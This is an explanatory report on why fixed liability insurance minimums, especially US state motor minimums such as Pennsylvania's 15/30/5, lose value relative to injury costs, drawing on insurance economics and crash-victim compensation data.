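# Why Mandated Liability Minimums Fall Behind Real Harms, and What This Means for AI Developers

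## What is a liability minimum, and what is it for?

A liability minimum is the smallest amount of liability cover that the law requires a person or firm to hold before doing something that could injure other people. Drivers are the most familiar example, but many hazardous businesses must also hold cover. Lawmakers usually set the minimum as a fixed dollar amount. Injuries cost more to treat and compensate over time, so an unchanged minimum covers less and less of the harm. American motor insurance minimums have lagged behind these costs for a long time. How much this matters depends on what the cover does and why the law requires it.

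### Liability insurance and its limits

Someone who injures another person may owe damages under one of two main rules. Under negligence, injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees to pay these damages for the injurer in return for a premium. Economists call a premium "fair" if it equals the average payout the insurer expects, with nothing added for overheads or profit.

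An insurer pays claims only up to the policy limit. American motor policies usually have three limits, which insurers and statutes write as a row of numbers called split limits. *Raising compulsory automobile insurance minimum amounts* (Robinette and Wachtel, 2019), a study of Pennsylvania's law, explains that the first number is the most the insurer will pay for one person's injuries, the second the most for all injuries in a crash, and the third the most for damaged property, all in thousands of dollars. Suppose a driver with 25/50/25 cover injures three people, each with losses of $40,000. The per-person limit would allow $25,000 each, or $75,000 in all, but the per-crash limit caps the total at $50,000. The victims' losses total $120,000, so $70,000 remains unpaid.

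The driver still legally owes that $70,000, but victims seldom collect much of it. In *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law in Action*, Baker interviewed personal injury lawyers in Connecticut and described moral and practical barriers to collecting "blood money", their term for money from an individual defendant's own pocket. Doctors have far more assets than most drivers, but Silver, Hyman and colleagues (2015) report much the same from Texas malpractice cases in *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money*. Policy limits often capped what patients recovered, whether the case settled or went to trial, and doctors' personal payments were rare and usually small. So, at least when the defendant is an individual, the policy limit is close to the most a victim can recover in practice.

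Victims and others bear the rest of the loss. Some victims have bought cover against drivers with too little insurance or none; others rely on health insurance, sick pay or savings. Hospitals write off some bills. The public pays through Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, which is for people with low incomes. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, worked out who bore the $340 billion that crashes cost the American economy in 2019. Private insurers of all kinds paid about 54%, the victims themselves 23% and governments 9%. The remaining 14% fell on others, including employers, travellers stuck in the resulting traffic and hospitals with unpaid bills. These shares cover all crash costs, not just losses above a policy limit, so they are only a guide to who pays.

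A crash can also leave someone poor or disabled enough to qualify for Medicaid. Earlier research that Blincoe and colleagues draw on found that this was how roughly 22% of working-age adults whose hospital stay after a crash was covered by Medicaid had qualified. About a third of that group stayed on Medicaid indefinitely, so the public paid for all their medical care, including care unrelated to the crash.

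### Compulsory insurance and financial responsibility laws

Many American states dealt with unpaid crash losses through financial responsibility laws, which required proof of ability to pay only after something had gone wrong, rather than insurance in advance. *Compulsory Auto Liability Insurance; Issues and Information* (1981), a staff report by the Arkansas Bureau of Legislative Research for state legislators, sorts these laws into two types. A "security" law required drivers and owners, after a crash, to show that they could pay any damages that might result. In Arkansas this applied once the damage passed $250, and a driver could comply with an insurance policy already in force, a bond, a deposit of money or securities, or proof of being self-insured. A "future-proof" law required people who had been convicted of serious traffic offences, or had failed to pay a court judgment after a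 crash, to show that they could pay for any future crash.

Compulsory insurance applies the test earlier, by requiring drivers to show cover before they register a car. Twenty-three states had such a law when the Arkansas report appeared. Nearly all do now, and New Hampshire is the exception usually cited. Drivers there don't have to buy insurance at the outset, but they must prove financial responsibility after certain convictions, or after a crash that injures or kills someone or does more than $1,000 of property damage.

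A driver with no insurance or savings cannot post security after a crash, so a law that requires it only then does not help the first victim. At best, it protects people the driver might hit later. Some states tried to cover this gap with "unsatisfied judgment funds", which paid victims from fees on uninsured motorists or levies on insurers.

The phrase "financial responsibility" now also has a broader meaning. A financial responsibility requirement is any legal duty to show that one can pay for harm one causes, whether through insurance, a bond, a guarantee or one's own assets. Compulsory motor insurance is one example.

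### Two purposes

The older and more obvious purpose is to get victims paid. Robinette and Wachtel treat this as the purpose of compulsory motor insurance, and quote a 1937 Massachusetts ruling that the state's law existed "to provide compensation to persons injured", not simply to protect the car's owner from loss. People buy ordinary liability insurance to protect what they own, whereas a compulsory minimum is meant to benefit others. On this view, the right test of the amount is whether it still pays for the injuries people suffer.

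Economists add that a liability minimum also serves to prevent harm, because people take more care, and think harder about whether to do a risky thing at all, when they have to pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who wrote the standard analysis, considers prevention a better justification than compensating victims. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he grants that concern for victims probably explains why most of these laws exist, but argues that lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to injured people. One survey cited in the paper found that victims received only 42% of what American defendants paid out, with lawyers and others taking the rest.

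A liability minimum can serve both to compensate victims and to encourage care. These purposes sometimes conflict, because an amount that would pay victims in full can, under some conditions, make injurers less careful.

### The judgment-proof problem

The law of damages deters carelessness only among people who have something to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed what happens when they do not. Lawyers sometimes reserve the term "judgment-proof" for people with no assets, but here it means any person or firm that could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. An injurer with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same amount they would lose if they had caused only $30,000 of harm.

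Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the injurer picks the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h*, which means adding care until the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. An injurer under strict liability who has assets *y*, smaller than *h*, and is not very averse to risk will instead minimise *x + p(x)y*, and so will stop adding care too soon. Such injurers also take up risky activities too readily, because they compare the benefit with only part of the cost. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant able to cause billions in losses.

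A negligence rule reduces the problem. An injurer who takes due care owes nothing, so taking care removes liability entirely rather than just making it less likely, and people whose assets are somewhat below the harm will still take proper care. But people with few enough assets will take too little care even under negligence. MacMinn (2002) pointed out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the comparison between the rules is less clear-cut when care requires money rather than effort.

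These injurers also won't buy enough insurance by choice. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward the $70,000 they could never have paid anyway, which protects the victim rather than them. People who dislike risk may still buy cover if their assets are large enough, but below some level they will buy none. This is the economic case for making insurance compulsory. Large firms face the same problem only when the possible loss exceeds their much larger assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this point to companies developing the most capable AI systems.

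### What a requirement can and cannot fix

Compulsory cover makes the injurer pay a yearly premium for losses they would never have paid themselves. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, they face an expected cost of $1,000. With $500,000 of cover they pay a fair premium of $5,000, which is closer to the true expected harm of $10,000 and gives them more reason to consider whether the activity is worth it. They may also have more reason to be careful, because cutting the probability of harm by a tenth of a percentage point takes $500 off the premium, whereas it would have saved them only $100 in expected cost without insurance.

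That last step works only if the insurer can observe how much care the injurer takes and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise careful and careless injurers pay the same premium, and insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. In Shavell's earlier paper, injurers who must buy full cover take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and none if they can't. Suppose a utility worth $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility might skimp on training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk. The later paper adds that paying the premium can itself weaken the incentive to take care. A person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose, and so has a little less reason to be careful, even if a bad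 accident would ruin them either way.

Trout lists several ways insurers can keep a check on their customers: deductibles, premiums priced to the individual customer, monitoring, safety conditions and refusal to insure. These measures work better for things an inspector can check, such as whether a plant has fitted a valve, than for day-to-day conduct.

The law could instead require anyone who takes part to own a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out the people with the weakest reasons to be careful without weakening anyone's incentive to be careful. But it is crude, as an example in Shavell's 1986 paper shows. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected losses are about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay $100,000 to run the plant ought to be able to, and a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some of those people. For that reason, the best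 asset requirement in the 2005 model is always lower than the harm.

Compulsory insurance is better than an asset requirement at separating people who should go ahead with an activity from those who should not. Suppose an activity has a fixed 10% chance of causing harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Some people would gain 15 from it and should go ahead, but a larger group would gain only 5 and should not. An asset requirement of 50 deters the second group, but it also bars everyone in the first group who owns less than 50. Compulsory cover of 100 costs 10, which deters the second group and lets in anyone in the first who can afford the premium.

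Shavell proves that when insurers can observe how much care people take, the best requirement that can be met with either insurance or assets is always better than the best one that counts only assets. When insurers can't observe care, either kind may be better. Even with good monitoring, the ideal minimum may be lower than the full harm, because some individuals who ought to take part in the activity couldn't afford the premium. This matters less for firms, which can borrow against their expected profits. Harm to a firm's own customers is a separate exception, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for the product, which gives the firm some incentive to reduce it.

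Texas oil drilling provides a fair test of the theory. A 2001 rule required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that environmental outcomes among small firms improved substantially, while production moved towards larger firms with better records. Insurers set premiums partly on each driller's safety history, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Risky business* (2019). Violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers and barely changed among large ones, as one would expect if small firms had been counting on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage. Part of the fall came from the worst operators leaving the business. The evidence comes from a single industry in which insurers could learn a good deal about past conduct from the regulator's files,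 so it supports the argument mainly where Shavell's condition holds.

### What erosion does to prevention

The following example shows what happens when a minimum loses value. An activity can cause $1 million of harm. A precaution costing $5,000 a year cuts the annual probability of that harm from 2% to 1%, reducing expected harm by $10,000 a year, so it is worth taking. The injurer can afford a premium but has no assets that a court could reach. Liability is strict, and the insurer can see whether the precaution is in place and charges a fair price.

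| Cover held, in constant dollars | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Saving | Worth $5,000 to the injurer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| $300,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | No |
| $600,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

With a minimum of $600,000, the injurer takes the precaution. If prices then double and the legislature doesn't raise the minimum, its real value falls to $300,000, the injurer's saving from the precaution shrinks to $3,000, and the injurer drops the precaution. Accidents become twice as likely, and a victim who would have recovered 60% of the loss now recovers 30%.

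The switch happens well before prices double, when the real value of the cover falls below $500,000. At 3% inflation, that takes a little over six years. More generally, a precaution lasts only while the coverage ratio (the minimum divided by the harm) is above the ratio of the precaution's cost to its benefit, which here is one half. A measure that prevents ten dollars of harm for each dollar spent would last until the coverage ratio fell to a tenth. As the minimum loses value, moderately worthwhile precautions therefore disappear first and the most cost-effective ones last.

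If courts instead applied a negligence rule without error, an injurer who took the precaution would owe nothing and pay no premium. With $300,000 of cover, the precaution would therefore save $6,000 in premiums, and the injurer would have a financial reason to take it until cover fell below $250,000. People also have reasons to be careful that don't depend on insurance, such as fear of prosecution or, for drivers, fear of being hurt themselves.

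If the insurer cannot see a precaution, taking it does not lower the premium at any level of cover, so a falling minimum cannot weaken the premium's incentive for care. Injurers with some assets might become more careful as the cover shrinks, because they could lose more of what they own. Their victims would still recover less, and people deciding whether to take the risk at all would face a premium that reflects less of the danger.

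## How far have motor insurance minimums fallen behind?

Pennsylvania set its motor insurance minimum at 15/30/5 in 1974 and has never raised it. California kept the same amounts from 1967 until the start of 2025. Other states have raised their minimums more often, though not always by enough to catch up with costs.

### The amounts and their dates

Each state legislature sets its own amounts. The table includes some of the lowest and some of the highest.

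| State | Amounts | Year set | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15/30/5 | 1967 | 30/60/15 from January 2025 |
| Pennsylvania | 15/30/5 | 1974 | None by August 2026 |
| Alaska | 25/50/10 | In force in 1975 | 50/100/25 by 1989, none since |
| Vermont | $25,000 per person | 1996 | None by 2020 |
| Florida | 10/20/10 | In force by 2020 | None by January 2026 |
| Maine | 50/100/25 | In force by 2020 | None by January 2026 |

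California's new amounts come from a 2022 act that doubled the required cover for injuries and tripled it for property. In *Increase in Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the state's insurance commissioner, Lara (2023), called it the first update in 56 years. Florida's figures are not strictly comparable with the others because, as Robinette and Wachtel note, its personal injury cover is no-fault, so it covers the insured driver whoever caused the crash.

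In early 2020, only Florida required less than Pennsylvania. California and New Jersey required the same as Pennsylvania, but both have since raised their minimums. Increases also took effect in Virginia, North Carolina and Utah in 2025, according to *The Case for Raising Auto Insurance Minimums* (2026) by the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and campaigns for higher minimums.

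Pennsylvania has had opportunities to change its minimums. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Motor Vehicle Financial Responsibility Law* (1984), which replaced an earlier law, lists them among its definitions. In 1990 the legislature added ten definitions to the same section but did not change the minimums. PennDOT's *Insurance Law Overview and Frequently Asked Questions* still gave them as 15/30/5 in August 2026.

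### How fast a fixed minimum loses value

Suppose a legislature sets a minimum *M* when a typical serious injury costs *H*, and that cost then grows at a rate *g* each year. After *t* years the coverage ratio (the minimum divided by the harm) is

*M* / (*H* × (1 + *g*)ᵗ).

The ratio falls by the same proportion every year. It reaches half its starting value when (1 + *g*)ᵗ equals 2, which happens after

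ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If costs grow at 2.8% a year, the ratio halves in about 25 years. At 4.2%, it halves in about 17 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same answers.

A generous minimum halves in value as quickly as a meagre one. But victims lose the most coverage in the first years without an update. If a minimum covered the whole harm when it was new, and the harm then grew by 2.8% a year, it would cover 76% after ten years and 58% after twenty, a loss of 24 percentage points in the first decade and 18 in the second.

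The formula also gives the increase needed to catch up. A legislature that waits one halving time has to double the minimum to restore its value, and one that waits two has to quadruple it.

### Pennsylvania since 1974

Robinette and Wachtel adjusted Pennsylvania's amounts for inflation up to 2019, using Philadelphia consumer prices and then national medical care prices. Consumer prices had risen almost fivefold and medical prices almost twelvefold.

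| Amount set in 1974 | Equivalent in 2019, general prices | Equivalent in 2019, medical prices |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 per person | $73,307 | $176,471 |
| $30,000 per crash | $146,614 | $352,942 |
| $5,000 for property | $24,436 | Not applicable |

By 2019, the per-person minimum had kept 20% of its 1974 value when adjusted for general prices and 8.5% when adjusted for medical prices. General prices had therefore grown by an average of about 3.6% a year and medical prices by about 5.6%, which would halve the coverage ratio roughly every 20 and 13 years, respectively. General prices have risen further since 2019, and at the same average pace the minimum would be worth about 16% of its 1974 value in 2026.

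California's minimums did not change for 58 years, long enough at the same 3.6% rate for their value to halve nearly three times. Restoring that value would have taken an almost eightfold increase. The state instead doubled its injury minimums, which at that rate brought them back to about a quarter of their 1967 value.

Robinette and Wachtel found that a helicopter ambulance from the medical centre in Hershey, Pennsylvania, cost a flat $24,205 in 2019, plus $301 a mile. The flat fee alone would use up the $15,000 available to one victim before any hospital treatment. In 1974 the average car cost $4,441, so the $5,000 property minimum would have replaced one. By 2019 the average new car sold for $37,149, and $5,000 would have covered only 13% of that price.

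Some insurers sell the Pennsylvania minimum as a single combined limit of $35,000, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Learn About Insurance*. That limit has to cover all injuries and property damage in a crash, yet it is less than the average price of a new car in 2019.

Even the proposed increases would mostly leave the minimums well below their 1974 value. A 2019 bill that Robinette and Wachtel supported would have raised them to 30/60/15, but $30,000 is about two-fifths of the inflation-adjusted 1974 minimum for one victim. Romero reported in *Pennsylvania bill pushes insurers to raise property damage coverage* that a bill introduced in June 2025 would raise the property minimum to $25,000. That is roughly the 1974 minimum in 2019 dollars. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and the tracking service BillTrack50 (2025) lists no progress since.

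### Which costs should the minimum follow?

The gap between $73,000 and $176,000 is large enough to matter for policy, but neither figure is simply the right one, because the costs of a crash grow at different rates. An injury claim can include medical care, lost wages, and pain and suffering, and there is usually a damaged car as well.

Vermont's per-person minimum of $25,000 has not changed since 1996, and how far it has fallen behind depends heavily on the measure used. *How Purchasing Power Has Changed Since 1996* (Woolf, 2020), a paper for a Vermont trial lawyers' group, adjusts the minimum in three ways. The personal consumption deflator is the inflation measure that the Federal Reserve uses. The growth rates and halving times below are calculated from Woolf's totals.

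| Measure | Equivalent of $25,000 in 2019 | Average growth a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal consumption deflator | $36,127 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Consumer prices | $40,917 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| Medical prices | $54,585 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Vermont's minimum had therefore kept between 46% and 69% of its value, depending on the measure. All three rates are lower than Pennsylvania's rate for medical care, and the two general measures are well below Pennsylvania's 3.6%, mainly because Woolf's period excludes the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. Inflation differs between periods, so a halving time calculated from one is a poor forecast for another.

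Another measure could be built from the parts of a claim. Suppose half of a typical injury claim is medical care and half is lost earnings, which grow in line with household income. Woolf reports that median household income in Vermont rose by 71.5% between 1996 and 2018. On these assumptions, the $25,000 minimum would have needed to reach about $48,700 by 2019. A larger share of medical costs would move the figure closer to $54,585.

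Pain and suffering has no market price. If insurers and juries set compensation for it in proportion to medical bills, that compensation grows as fast as the bills. If they use customary round sums, it may grow more slowly. Medical price indices track the price of a given treatment, not how much treatment a patient receives. A patient who now has scans and operations that didn't exist in 1974 therefore has a larger bill than the change in prices implies.

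Price indices can also understate the harm when a car is damaged. Woolf explains that government statisticians adjust them for improvements in quality, which is why the official price of televisions fell by more than 97% over the period. That adjustment makes sense for measuring living standards, but a careless driver owes for the car actually hit, including the airbags and cameras that a 1974 model lacked. Adjusted for general prices, Pennsylvania's property minimum comes to $24,436, about two-thirds of the average price of a new car in 2019. To match the rise in new car prices, it would have had to reach nearly $42,000. New car prices are an imperfect guide too, since many of the cars in crashes are old and most can be repaired. The American Association for Justice says one in five collisions ends in a total loss.

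Victims' full losses, including the part that no liability policy paid, would be a better measure of the growth in harm than insurers' payments. Those payments reflect the actual mix of claims, but an insurer stops paying at the policy limit. Where many drivers carry only the minimum, a fixed minimum holds down the average payment, so an index built on payments would understate the growth in harm.

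The true decline in Pennsylvania's minimums for injury coverage probably lies between the two figures that Robinette and Wachtel give. By either figure, those minimums have lost at least four-fifths of their value.

### Were the original amounts ever adequate?

Adjusting a minimum for inflation restores only the value it had when the legislature set it. If $15,000 covered 60% of the cost of a typical serious injury in 1974, and that cost rose with general prices, the adjusted minimum would still have left 40% unpaid in 2019. The unadjusted $15,000 would have covered about 12%.

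There is little sign that states based their minimums on a common estimate of what injuries cost. The Arkansas Legislative Council's staff report on compulsory insurance surveyed the minimums in force around 1980. Arkansas required 10/20/5, California and Colorado 15/30/5, Connecticut 20/40/5 and Alaska 25/50/10. Alaska is expensive, but it seems unlikely that an injury there cost two and a half times as much as the same injury in Arkansas. The European Union, by contrast, aims to cover even very serious injuries in full, and its minimum per victim is more than €1 million.

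Some of the old American amounts were also never meant to do the whole job. Colorado's 15/30/5 belonged to a no-fault law that took effect in 1974. Under such a law, injured people claim first from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. The Alaska Legislature's *Colorado Auto Accident Reparation Act*, a summary of the law as it stood in 1981, lists what each policy had to provide on top of liability cover:

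- $25,000 for medical care
- $25,000 for rehabilitation
- up to $125 a week of lost income for a year
- $15 a day for help with tasks the injured person could no longer do
- $1,000 on death.

Crash victims in Colorado could sue if, for example, the injury was permanently disabling or needed more than $500 of care. The $15,000 of liability cover was therefore in addition to as much as $50,000 for treatment and rehabilitation. On its own, the $15,000 looks far less adequate than the whole system.

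This matters for Pennsylvania, which also had a no-fault law until 1984. Its current statute requires each policy to include just $5,000 of medical benefits. A victim with more serious injuries may need the other driver's liability cover to pay costs that a no-fault policy would once have paid. In that case, the $15,000 minimum has to cover more of the victim's costs than it did in 1974, and adjusting it only for prices understates how far protection has fallen. Health insurance reduces this effect because it pays many of these bills regardless of fault.

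### States that revised more often

Several states raised their minimums between 2009 and 2015. The table uses the amounts that Robinette and Wachtel collected from state laws. The last column shows how many years of 2.8% annual cost growth each increase in the per-person minimum would offset.

| State | Year | Old amounts | New amounts | Rise per person | Years of growth offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
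| Alabama | 2009 | 20/40/10 | 25/50/25 | 25% | 8 |
| Utah | 2009 | 25/50/15 | 25/65/15 | None | 0 |
| Louisiana | 2010 | 10/20/10 | 15/30/25 | 50% | 15 |
| Maryland | 2011 | 20/40/15 | 30/60/15 | 50% | 15 |
| Texas | 2011 | 25/50/25 | 30/60/25 | 20% | 7 |
| Ohio | 2013 | 12/25/7 | 25/50/25 | About 100% | About 25 |
| Illinois | 2015 | 20/40/15 | 25/50/20 | 25% | 8 |

Also in 2009, Oregon doubled its property minimum from $10,000 to $20,000. Alabama, Louisiana and Ohio likewise raised their property minimums by a larger proportion than their injury minimums.

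Whether an increase caught up depends on how long the old amount had been in force. Ohio's old amounts dated from around 1980 or earlier, so even doubling the per-person minimum probably did not restore its value. Maryland's injury amounts had also been in force for about thirty years, and a 50% increase made up for roughly half of that time. In 2009, Utah raised only the total for a crash, which helps when several people are hurt but not when there is a single victim. It raised its minimums again in 2025, after 16 years, a much shorter gap than California's or Pennsylvania's.

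Robinette and Wachtel recommend that states review their minimums at least once a decade. If each review fully restored the minimum and costs grew at 2.8% a year, the coverage ratio would never fall below 76% of its starting value and would average about 87%. At the same growth rate, the ratio for a minimum left unchanged for fifty years would fall to 25% of its starting value and average 54%. Coverage would be lower than under full restoration if a review led to only a partial increase or none.

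Alaska started from a higher level than most states. It made insurance compulsory from January 1985, according to *Overview, HB 68*, a memo to state legislators (Poppe, 1985). Its per-person amount rose from $25,000 in Alaska Legislature records of 1975 to $50,000 in *An Act Relating to motor vehicle liability insurance and vehicle registration* (Alaska Legislature, 1989). American consumer prices more than doubled over those years, so the increase fell somewhat short of inflation. Alaska DMV's *Mandatory Insurance* page still listed 50/100/25 in August 2026. After 37 years of price growth at 2.8% a year, $50,000 covers a little over a third of what it covered in 1989.

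## How much of their losses do crash victims fail to recover?

Researchers have repeatedly found since the 1960s that people with minor injuries often recover more than their bills and lost pay, while people with severe injuries usually recover only a small part of theirs. Low liability minimums contribute to this pattern, but so do uninsured drivers, crashes where nobody else was at fault, and how lawyers and insurers settle claims.

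### What surveys of victims found

The first large American study, reported by a Columbia University committee in 1932, found that victims usually received some compensation if the driver was insured and none if the driver was uninsured. Social security and health insurance barely existed then, so victims who could not collect from the driver had few other sources of help.

*Automobile Accident Costs and Payments* (Conard, Morgan and colleagues, 1964) examined the losses of people hurt in Michigan crashes, mainly in 1958. The researchers sent a short questionnaire to 2,782 people drawn from police accident reports, then interviewed those with serious injuries at length. Because lawsuits took years to finish, they also interviewed people who had sued in 1957 over earlier crashes. An injury counted as serious if it caused death or lasting impairment, kept the victim in hospital for at least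 three weeks, or cost at least $500 to treat. The researchers added up medical bills, property damage, and past and future lost income, but left out pain and suffering because they had no workable way to measure it.

About 86,100 people lost a total of $178 million. They recovered or expected to recover $94 million from all sources, or 53% of their losses. Only $47 million, about 26% of the losses, came from the people who might have been at fault or from their insurers. Most of the rest came from the victims' own insurance.

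About 64% of victims lost less than $500 each and accounted for 8% of total losses, while the 3% who lost $10,000 or more accounted for 57%. Victims with larger losses tended to recover a smaller share of them. Among people with serious injuries, nearly a third of those who lost under $1,000 received much more than they had lost, compared with one in twenty of those who lost $25,000 or more (roughly $220,000 in 2019 prices). About two-thirds of the people with the most severe losses recovered less than a quarter of what they had lost, even counting their own insurance, and nobody who lost more than $25,000 had a settlement that came close to covering it.

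Other surveys of the period found the same pattern. In a University of Pennsylvania survey cited by Conard and colleagues, people with losses under $100 frequently received five times what they had lost, while those with losses over $3,000 most often received less than half. Nationally, the US Department of Transportation found around 1970 that innocent victims with losses under $500 recovered about four and a half times their loss on average, while those with major injuries recovered about a third.

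The surveys compared payments with economic losses alone, but the law also allows damages for pain and suffering. A victim who received twice their medical bills and lost wages was therefore not necessarily "overpaid." Still, some of the excess seems to reflect bargaining. Insurers sometimes paid small "nuisance" settlements to avoid a dispute, even when they had little reason to think their driver was liable.

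Not every shortfall means that the system failed, either, because liability law was never meant to pay people who caused their own injuries or were hurt through nobody's negligence. In Michigan, 45% of people with serious injuries received no settlement at all, and Conard and colleagues warned that the law might have been working as intended. It is harder to defend underpaying the people who did settle. In theory, a claimant should win everything or nothing, but both sides usually preferred to compromise rather than risk a trial.

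*Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991) reported on a national survey of accidents of all kinds by RAND, a research organisation. Accidental injuries cost about 4% of national output, and much of that fell on the injured people and their households. Only 19% of injured people considered a liability claim. Crash victims claimed more often than others because they were more likely to have serious injuries and to blame somebody else. So some losses go unpaid because the victim never claims, and changing the minimum would not alter that.

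### How a policy limit becomes a ceiling

Suppose a crash costs a victim $200,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and the at-fault driver has liability insurance that pays up to $25,000 per person. The victim's lawyer learns the limit and demands all of it. The insurer has little reason to refuse, because American courts can make an insurer pay the whole verdict if it unreasonably rejects an offer to settle within the limit. The insurer pays the $25,000, and the victim signs a release that ends the claim against the driver. If the lawyer takes a third, the victim keeps about $16,700, and a health insurer that paid the hospital may seek some of that back.

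The victim could instead sue for the other $175,000. But people who buy the minimum seldom own much, the law protects some of what they do own, and bankruptcy may cancel the rest of the debt. A lawyer paid a share of the recovery would work for years and earn very little.

Baker's interviews about "blood money" and the Texas records that Silver and colleagues studied both suggest that defendants rarely pay above their policy limits, but the interviews cannot show how often it happens, and the records cover doctors rather than drivers. The closest thing to a count for motor claims is the Michigan survey, which found that insurers paid practically all the damages and defendants themselves paid an almost negligible amount.

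Something also seems to have limited payment on the largest claims in Michigan. Among serious injuries, settlements and losses were spread across the lower ranges in similar proportions, but 20% of victims lost more than $10,000 and only 8% of settlements were that large. Policy limits would produce this gap, although Conard and colleagues did not separate the effect of limits from that of weak cases and compromise.

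*The Benefits and Savings of Auto-Choice*, a paper from Congress's Joint Economic Committee, notes that the driver who causes the injury usually chose the liability limit. The victim had no say in it. The law controls that choice only by setting a minimum.

### Uninsured and underinsured drivers today

According to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025), the source of the most widely quoted current figure, 33.4% of drivers were uninsured or underinsured in 2023, ten percentage points more than in 2017. The uninsured share rose from 12.4% to 15.4% over those years, with most of the jump in 2020, and the underinsured share rose from 10.6% to 18.0%.

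These numbers come from insurance claims. Many motorists buy underinsured motorist cover, which pays when their losses exceed the at-fault driver's liability cover. The Council compares these claims with claims against drivers' injury liability cover. The 18% is therefore closer to a share of injury claims than to a share of drivers on the road, because it leaves out drivers with small policies who never hit anybody. Autobody News reported that an earlier edition of the Council's figures used data from ten insurers with about half the market.

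The rate depends on both the limits drivers chose and how much victims say they lost. The Insurance Research Council attributes the recent rise to larger injury claims. That fits the argument that fixed limits fall behind rising costs, but it doesn't show how many of the drivers involved carried only the minimum.

Places with the same minimum can have very different underinsured rates, so the rate is not a reliable measure of the minimum. In 2023, Colorado had the highest rate, at 49.7%, and the District of Columbia had the lowest, at 4.6%, though both require $25,000 per person. The gap more likely reflects differences in medical costs, in how many people buy the extra cover, and in the rules for claiming on it. The District did, however, have the highest uninsured rate in the country in 2022, at 25.2% (Insurance Research Council, 2023).

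The Council also revises its estimates. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, quotes a Council estimate of 12.6% for the 2019 uninsured rate, but the Council's 2023 release put that rate at 11.1% and its latest report puts it at 11.6%. An earlier edition showed the underinsured rate rising 3.1 points between 2017 and 2022, while the latest figures show a rise of 5.3 points. The upward trend looks secure, but a change of about a point in a single year means little.

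The size of the minimum makes no difference to the victim of an uninsured driver. Raising the minimum could even create more of these victims if some drivers responded by dropping their insurance, although the evidence on that is contested.

### What the $340 billion includes

The American Association for Justice cites the federal finding that insurers paid only 54% of crash costs in arguing for higher minimums. It says that hospitals, charities and taxpayers bear whatever insurers and victims do not pay. The breakdown published by Blincoe and colleagues divides that remainder differently. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and some columns do not sum exactly because of rounding.

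| Cost | Total | Private insurers | Victims | Governments and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 115.3 | 83.2 | 32.1 | 0 |
| Lost earnings and household work | 106.3 | 38.6 | 43.8 | 23.9 |
| Insurance administration and legal costs | 46.2 | 45.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Congestion | 36.0 | 0 | 0 | 36.0 |
| Medical care | 30.9 | 14.9 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Workplace disruption and emergency services | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |
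| Total | 339.8 | 182.5 | 79.2 | 78.2 |

Congestion is the largest item in the last column. It covers the time, fuel and pollution of traffic stuck behind a crash, and liability insurance pays for none of it. Medical care that hospitals and charities provided without payment is only about $0.3 billion in this estimate. Much of the government share is tax that people would have paid on earnings they lost.

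The victims' column also includes losses other than unpaid liability claims. About two-fifths of it is damage to vehicles. Roughly a quarter of insured drivers have no collision cover for their own cars, and those who have it often pay for repairs themselves when the damage is below or near their deductible. Some of these drivers also caused the crash. Single-vehicle crashes accounted for 29% of all costs and 55% of deaths. In many of them there was no other driver to claim from, although an injured passenger or pedestrian might have had a claim against the driver.

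The 54% is also a poor measure of what insurance does for victims. A quarter of the insurers' $182.5 billion went to administration and legal costs, leaving about $137 billion, or 40% of the total. The 54% also covers insurers of every kind, including health insurers. If a higher minimum made a motor insurer pay a hospital bill that a health insurer now pays, the 54% would not change, even though the cost had moved to the driver who caused the crash.

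The $340 billion is too small in one respect, because it leaves out pain, disability and shortened lives. Blincoe and colleagues estimated a total of $1.37 trillion with those harms included. Victims can claim damages for some of this harm, but a policy limit caps the insurer's total payment, including these damages.

### Payment by severity of injury

The part of the federal study that covers only medical costs and lost work is more useful. It shows the same pattern as the Michigan survey from sixty years earlier.

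| Injury | People in 2019 | Average medical and work loss | Share paid by motor insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3,875,000 | $5,400 | 86% |
| Moderate | 427,000 | $45,300 | 69% |
| Serious | 141,000 | $201,000 | 58% |
| Severe | 19,000 | $535,000 | 27% |
| Critical | 7,000 | $796,000 | 18% |
| Fatal | 36,500 | $1,395,000 | 12% |

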